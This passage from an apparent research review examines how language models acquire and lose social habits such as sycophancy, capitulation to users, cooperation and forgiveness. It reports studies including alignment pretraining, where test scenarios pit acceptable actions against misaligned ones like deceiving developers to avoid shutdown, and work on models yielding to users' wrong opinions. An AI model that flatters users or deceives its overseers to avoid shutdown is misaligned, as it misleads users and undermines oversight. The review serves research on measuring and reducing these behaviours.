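*Deep and shallow biases in language models*, the study of favorite answers in Olmo-3-7B, supports a similar division between pretraining and post-training, since most of the favorites that persisted after rewording came from pretraining. The researchers also found SFT examples that explain particular answers but could not trace most biases to any single example.

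The result of the swap may not generalize to other models. Whether the base model or the swapped data has more influence depends on how different the two bases and the two datasets are, and T5 and OLMo are very different models. Both are also old and small by current standards. Neither had preference training in this experiment, so the experiment does not test the influence of raters.

Leaving out the later stages may matter less than expected for some behavior. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found that the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, when given only SFT, performed much like the production models on safety tests. Capitulation is an exception, since it more than doubled during OLMo-3's preference training.

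### Later swaps

The later experiment closest to a swap on social matters suggests the opposite. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-3 base models on two datasets and asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration. In WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant answers are neutral, while in Alpaca, a dataset of machine-written instructions and answers, 67% support the position in question.

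Both base models adopted the stances in the data used for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On immigration, WildChat raised the share of neutral answers from the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca left that share almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Ordinary preference training then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar stances. When the researchers wrote pairs that took opposite stances, direct preference optimization (DPO) shifted the model's stance, but only partway if SFT had taught it the opposite view.

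Opinions may follow the data more closely than biases do because the training answers express them directly. An answer about immigration shows the model which stance to take, while few instruction examples contain a decoy or a majority. If this explanation is right, flattery and agreement should respond to a data swap as opinions do, since example answers often contain both, and retaliation should respond more like the biases. Nobody has tested this prediction.

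Other experiments carry out half of the design by applying several kinds of post-training to one base model. Huang and Cai found that models post-trained from the same base yield on different items. Such models can also differ in how much they yield. Gupta and colleagues compared Meta's instruct version of Llama-3.1-8B with Tülu 3, which starts from the same base. A misleading cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by 15 to 16 percentage points less in Meta's version than in Tülu 3.

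In *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four assistants built on that base reply to each other's forum posts. When replying to the same Tülu 3 model, the assistants hedged (softened their claims) in 16% to 34% of replies, depending on the assistant. One trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1 hedged in 34% of its replies to a copy of itself but in only 16% of its replies to Tülu 3. The researchers detected hedging with a list of phrases, and the results matched a language model's judgments only fairly well. Because both experiments used a single base model, neither can show whether changing the base would have mattered more than changing the post-training.

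Gupta and colleagues also swapped attention patterns, rather than training data, between checkpoints. In Tülu 3 and OLMo-2, the final reinforcement learning stage made models more responsive to misleading cues in 12 of 13 tests. The researchers ran the checkpoints from before and after that stage with each other's attention patterns in six middle layers. When the cue was an answer suggested by the user, the swap moved each checkpoint's responsiveness 61% to 73% of the way to the other's. So most of the responsiveness to this cue that the stage added comes from a change in which parts of the prompt these layers draw on.

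Three of the four combinations needed for a preference-data swap on capitulation already exist. The Qwen answer pairs that Blank and colleagues used increased capitulation in both OLMo-3 and Tülu 3, which have different base models, while Tülu 3's own preference data slightly reduced it. In these three cases, whether capitulation rose or fell varied with the preference data. The missing combination is OLMo-3 trained on Tülu 3's preference data.

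## Attempts to change the habits at each stage of training

A developer who knows where a habit comes from seems to know where to change it. A habit inherited from pretraining would call for different pretraining text, and one added later would call for different example answers or rewards. Blank and colleagues provide direct evidence for the second half of this argument. They traced a rise in OLMo-3's capitulation to its preference pairs, and when they reversed the labels on those pairs, capitulation fell instead.

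A habit can also change at a stage that didn't produce it. The reward formula includes an answer's starting probability but not where that probability came from, so a reward that favors correction makes agreement rarer whether the habit came from human writing or from fine-tuning. Developers can therefore work on the same habit at several stages, but the stages differ in how far the change spreads to untrained situations and how well it survives later training.

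### Pretraining text about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed about 9% of the pretraining data to take out most documents about AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions. The systems act badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Other language models wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction.

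The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid being shut down. The invented documents covered 2,671 of these scenarios. The other 1,503 test transfer to scenarios the documents didn't cover. All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining text | Base, covered scenarios | Post-trained, covered | Base, other scenarios | Post-trained, other |
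|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| AI documents removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

The ordinary base model's score of 45% is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so the good examples gave a strong preference to a model that had almost none.

Much of that preference survived post-training. On the covered scenarios, the gap between the ordinary model and the one with good examples was 35.5 points before post-training. Afterwards it was 21.7 points (about 60% of the original gap) when the prompt contained only the question, and 28.6 points (about 80%) when the prompt also said that the model was an AI assistant, much as the base models' prompts had.

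The effect of the bad examples is harder to explain, because the assistant trained on them ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct. Timing also seems to matter. When they added bad examples only in the final billion tokens of pretraining, the base model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time, and the assistant still did so 45.7% of the time. Good examples added that late lowered the base model's rate to 0.9%, but post-training raised it to 15.2%. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

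Inserting the documents late makes the method practical, since a developer can apply it to an existing base model. But other training can apparently achieve a similar result. The released OLMo-3 7B, which was trained without these documents, chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time on the covered scenarios.

The change also seems fairly narrow. The base models differed little on a test of the Big Five personality traits, one of which is agreeableness. Long stories about good AI characters worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes decisions. Some of the scenarios involve sycophancy, but the main results combine it with deception, power-seeking and other behaviors. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining text can shape how an assistant acts, but not that it can make an assistant less conformist or more forgiving.

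### Training away sycophancy

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed an early remedy in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*. They attached invented user opinions to questions and fine-tuned models to give answers that didn't depend on the opinion. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, tried this on the assistant SmolLM3-3B, using 800 true/false questions. On 100 new questions, adding a user's opinion changed the model's answer 24% of the time before training and 1% of the time after.

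This method needs the right answer to every training question. Mytsyk and colleagues wanted a reward that doesn't, so they used the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The model answers one question 64 times, always with the same user opinion in the prompt. Each time it also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". If answer *i* picks option *k*, its reward is

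$$r_i = \ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k} - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{x}\,\|\,y_i)$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of the 64 answers that picked *k*, and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the 64 predicted shares for *k*. The first term is positive when an option is more common than the group predicted. The second term penalizes error in the prediction $y_i$ paired with that answer, and is zero when the prediction matches the actual shares.

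Suppose the user wrongly believes that a statement is true. All 64 predictions put the share of "true" answers at 40%, but the actual share is 30%. The answer "true" then scores ln(0.30/0.40), or −0.29, on the first term, while "false" scores ln(0.70/0.60), or +0.15. Training therefore makes "false", the correct answer, more probable, even though the reward is computed without checking whether the statement is true.

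The idea is that agreement with the user is predictable, because the user's opinion is in every prompt. Accurate predictions already allow for the answers that repeat it, so those answers earn no bonus. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that honest answers earn more on average in a very large group, if each answer behaves like that of a survey respondent who has private information and makes the best possible prediction. When predictions are poor, the reward can favor answers that agree with the user. If the group in the example had predicted only 20% for "true", that answer would have scored +0.41. The proof also compares only rewards, so it does not guarantee that training will reduce sycophancy.

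In SmolLM3-3B, training reduced the share of answers that changed from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% on questions where the user stated an opinion, and fell by 2 points on questions where the user did not. The training took about 80 times as much computation as the method with known answers, which did slightly better.

The reason the reward worked is less clear. The prediction term alone reduced flips by 14 points, even though it doesn't depend on which answer the model gives, and the researchers can't explain this. The first term alone made the model give the same answer to every question. Its sycophancy score was excellent because it never flipped, and the researchers found the problem only when they checked its accuracy.

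The results also varied between models. With the ordinary test prompt, flips became slightly more common in Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, but the increases were not significant. Qwen3 had little room to improve, since its flip rate started at 10%. In separate runs on five-turn dialogues, all five models tested held their position for longer, and the gain was significant in three. However, these models had trained on the same kinds of dialogue they were tested on, and every answer was a choice between two options. Nobody tested whether the training also reduced flattery in open-ended advice.

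SmolLM3 shows that a late round of reinforcement learning can suppress one form of yielding even in a model family that had the habit before post-training. Its base model already yielded to users in the tests by Yang and colleagues. The penalty that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derived is meant only to stop reward training from adding sycophancy.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Developers can also write a reward that defines good conduct directly, without asking raters. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024) does this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points. Its deontological, or duty-based, reward penalizes defecting against a partner who has just cooperated.

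Training on the two rewards produces different habits. Suppose two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 4 while the partner earns nothing. Cooperating then raises the total from 4 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 4 if the partner defects. Cooperation is therefore always better under the utilitarian reward, and the model trained on it learned to cooperate whatever its partner had done. The deontological reward penalizes only betrayal, so it doesn't favor either response to a partner who has defected.

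Tennant and colleagues also used moral rewards to make a model unlearn a selfish strategy that they had taught it earlier. They both taught and corrected the strategy in post-training. Selfish behavior in released assistants may also come from post-training, since *Coopshift* found that those models cooperated less after SFT than before it.

Some of the learned strategies carried over to four other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model had learned a general moral rule. The same objection would apply to training by imitation. For example, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculates what a selfish and a moral player would do in a version of the prisoner's dilemma and fine-tunes GPT-4o on their choices.

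*Pedagogical Games* is a much harder test of transfer. It reports that a model trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. The reduction appeared only when the training games were repeated public goods games, in which a whole group shares the benefits of each contribution. Two-player reciprocity games, the type that Tennant and colleagues used, had no such effect. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model's ability. If cooperation in any game made a kinder character more likely, as the persona account might suggest, both types of game should have helped.

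### Whether models drift back

The strongest reason to change a habit in pretraining would be that later changes don't last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a post-trained model tends to return to its pretraining behavior when somebody trains it further. They call this elasticity and compare the two sets of training data to two springs joined end to end. When something pulls on the pair, the stiffer spring stretches less, and the larger dataset acts as the stiffer spring:

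$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

where $|D|$ is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much worse the model fits it after further training. The models of Tice and colleagues read about 550 billion tokens before post-training and about 4 billion in SFT. By this rule, further training on something else should damage what they learned in SFT about 140 times as much as what they learned before it.

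Ji and colleagues support the theory with two experiments. In the first, they saved three checkpoints during SFT and trained each on answers written by another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower error than the reverse. With Llama2-7B and one dataset, for example, training the third checkpoint on the first one's answers gave an error of 0.17, while training the first on the third one's answers gave 0.23. They conclude that models resist moving away from pretraining.

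In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. The models trained on the most safe or positive examples lost that behavior fastest and ended up less safe or less positive than the others. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as a model settling near its pretraining behavior. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

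Neither experiment establishes that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior. The first compares errors on different texts, and answers from a checkpoint with less fine-tuning may be easier to predict. Some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. In the second, the later training data contained examples of the opposite habit, so the models may have learned it from those examples. A higher starting score leaves more room to fall, which could explain the faster decline but not the lower final score. More training on one side of a contrast may also make the other side easier to learn.

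Another gap in the theory is that it describes a model that fits all its data at once, whereas real training goes through the datasets in order. This can give the latest dataset far more influence than its size suggests. Gupta and colleagues needed only about 200 ordinary assistant examples to move a base model far from its pretraining behavior and make it follow misleading cues in chat.

A better test would continue training on neutral text and check whether the old habit returns. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safety training, but a model can lose a new habit without recovering the old one. A simple pull toward pretrained habits also doesn't easily explain the experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which bad examples left the assistant better behaved than ordinary text did. Nobody seems to have run the neutral-text test on social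 habits.

### Steering altruism and forgiveness

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs without changing its weights, so no later training can undo it. Earlier experiments steered models away from misleading cues and toward the word "Cooperate". In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B toward altruism and forgiveness.

For altruism, they had the model respond to 50 written moral dilemmas, instructing it sometimes to be altruistic and sometimes to be selfish. They took the direction in the model's activations that separates the two kinds of response and added a multiple of it at one layer while the model played games. The dilemmas did not include these games, so any effect on the games is a form of transfer.

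In a dictator game with $100 to divide, the model gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with it. Offers also rose in two other games. Steering in the opposite direction worked poorly, and beyond a certain strength it made the model more generous in some games. Altruism and selfishness may therefore not be two ends of one scale inside the model. Very strong steering in either direction made the text less coherent.

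Steering toward forgiveness worked less well. GPT-4.1-mini rated the responses as more forgiving in every game as steering increased, but the model's choices became less forgiving in games about costly punishment, choosing a partner, and trusting a partner who had betrayed it before. In the trust game, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathize with the partner's difficulties and to stress what it might gain by investing.

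A developer who judged the steering by the model's words would have concluded that it worked. Any training that rewards how an answer sounds carries the same risk. Sun and Zhang also found that steering along a separate direction, for how altruistic the model expects others to be, changed those expectations more than steering along the altruism direction did. To make a model more cooperative, a developer may have to change both the model's behavior and its expectations of its partner.

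### The costs of changing a habit

Yielding is useful when the other person is right. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right by itself, and a user independently states an answer to each. The table shows the results for a user who is right 60% of the time and for one who is right 90% of the time.

| | User right 60% of the time | User right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which they disagree | 44 | 26 |
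| Model is right | 32 | 8 |
| User is right | 12 | 18 |

A model that never yields gets 80 answers right with either user, while one that always yields gets 60 right with the first and 90 with the second. The best policy is to yield only to the second user, which requires the model to judge how reliable people are. Wei and colleagues' method trains the model to ignore the user's opinion altogether, so it gives no practice in judging reliability. The flip score that Mytsyk and colleagues use has a related problem, because it also counts changes from wrong answers to right ones as sycophancy.

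Hussain and Nielbo found that released models already show this trade-off when faced with right and wrong majorities. Developers should therefore measure changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right, and reward a model for keeping right answers and giving up wrong ones.

A model that always cooperates can be exploited. With the payoffs in the utilitarian example, it earns nothing against a partner who always defects, while the partner earns 4 points per round. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) notes that earlier studies also found that ethical constraints encourage cooperation but can leave models open to exploitation by self-interested agents. The deontological reward is safer in this respect because it doesn't penalize retaliation. But it doesn't encourage retaliation either, so whether the model defends itself depends on what else the training rewards.

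Adding good examples during alignment pretraining lowered the average score on seven standard benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points. Knowledge and instruction following were less affected than some kinds of reasoning.

The last drawback affects researchers who use models in place of people. People sometimes follow a wrong majority, so a model that had learned never to follow others would probably simulate them poorly, however accurate its own answers were. Binz and colleagues found that ordinary assistant training already makes models worse at predicting people, while training on human choices, as was done with Centaur, can improve those predictions. One model may not be good at both answering accurately and simulating people. A developer can keep an unaltered base model for simulation, or change the habits with steering, which can be switched off.
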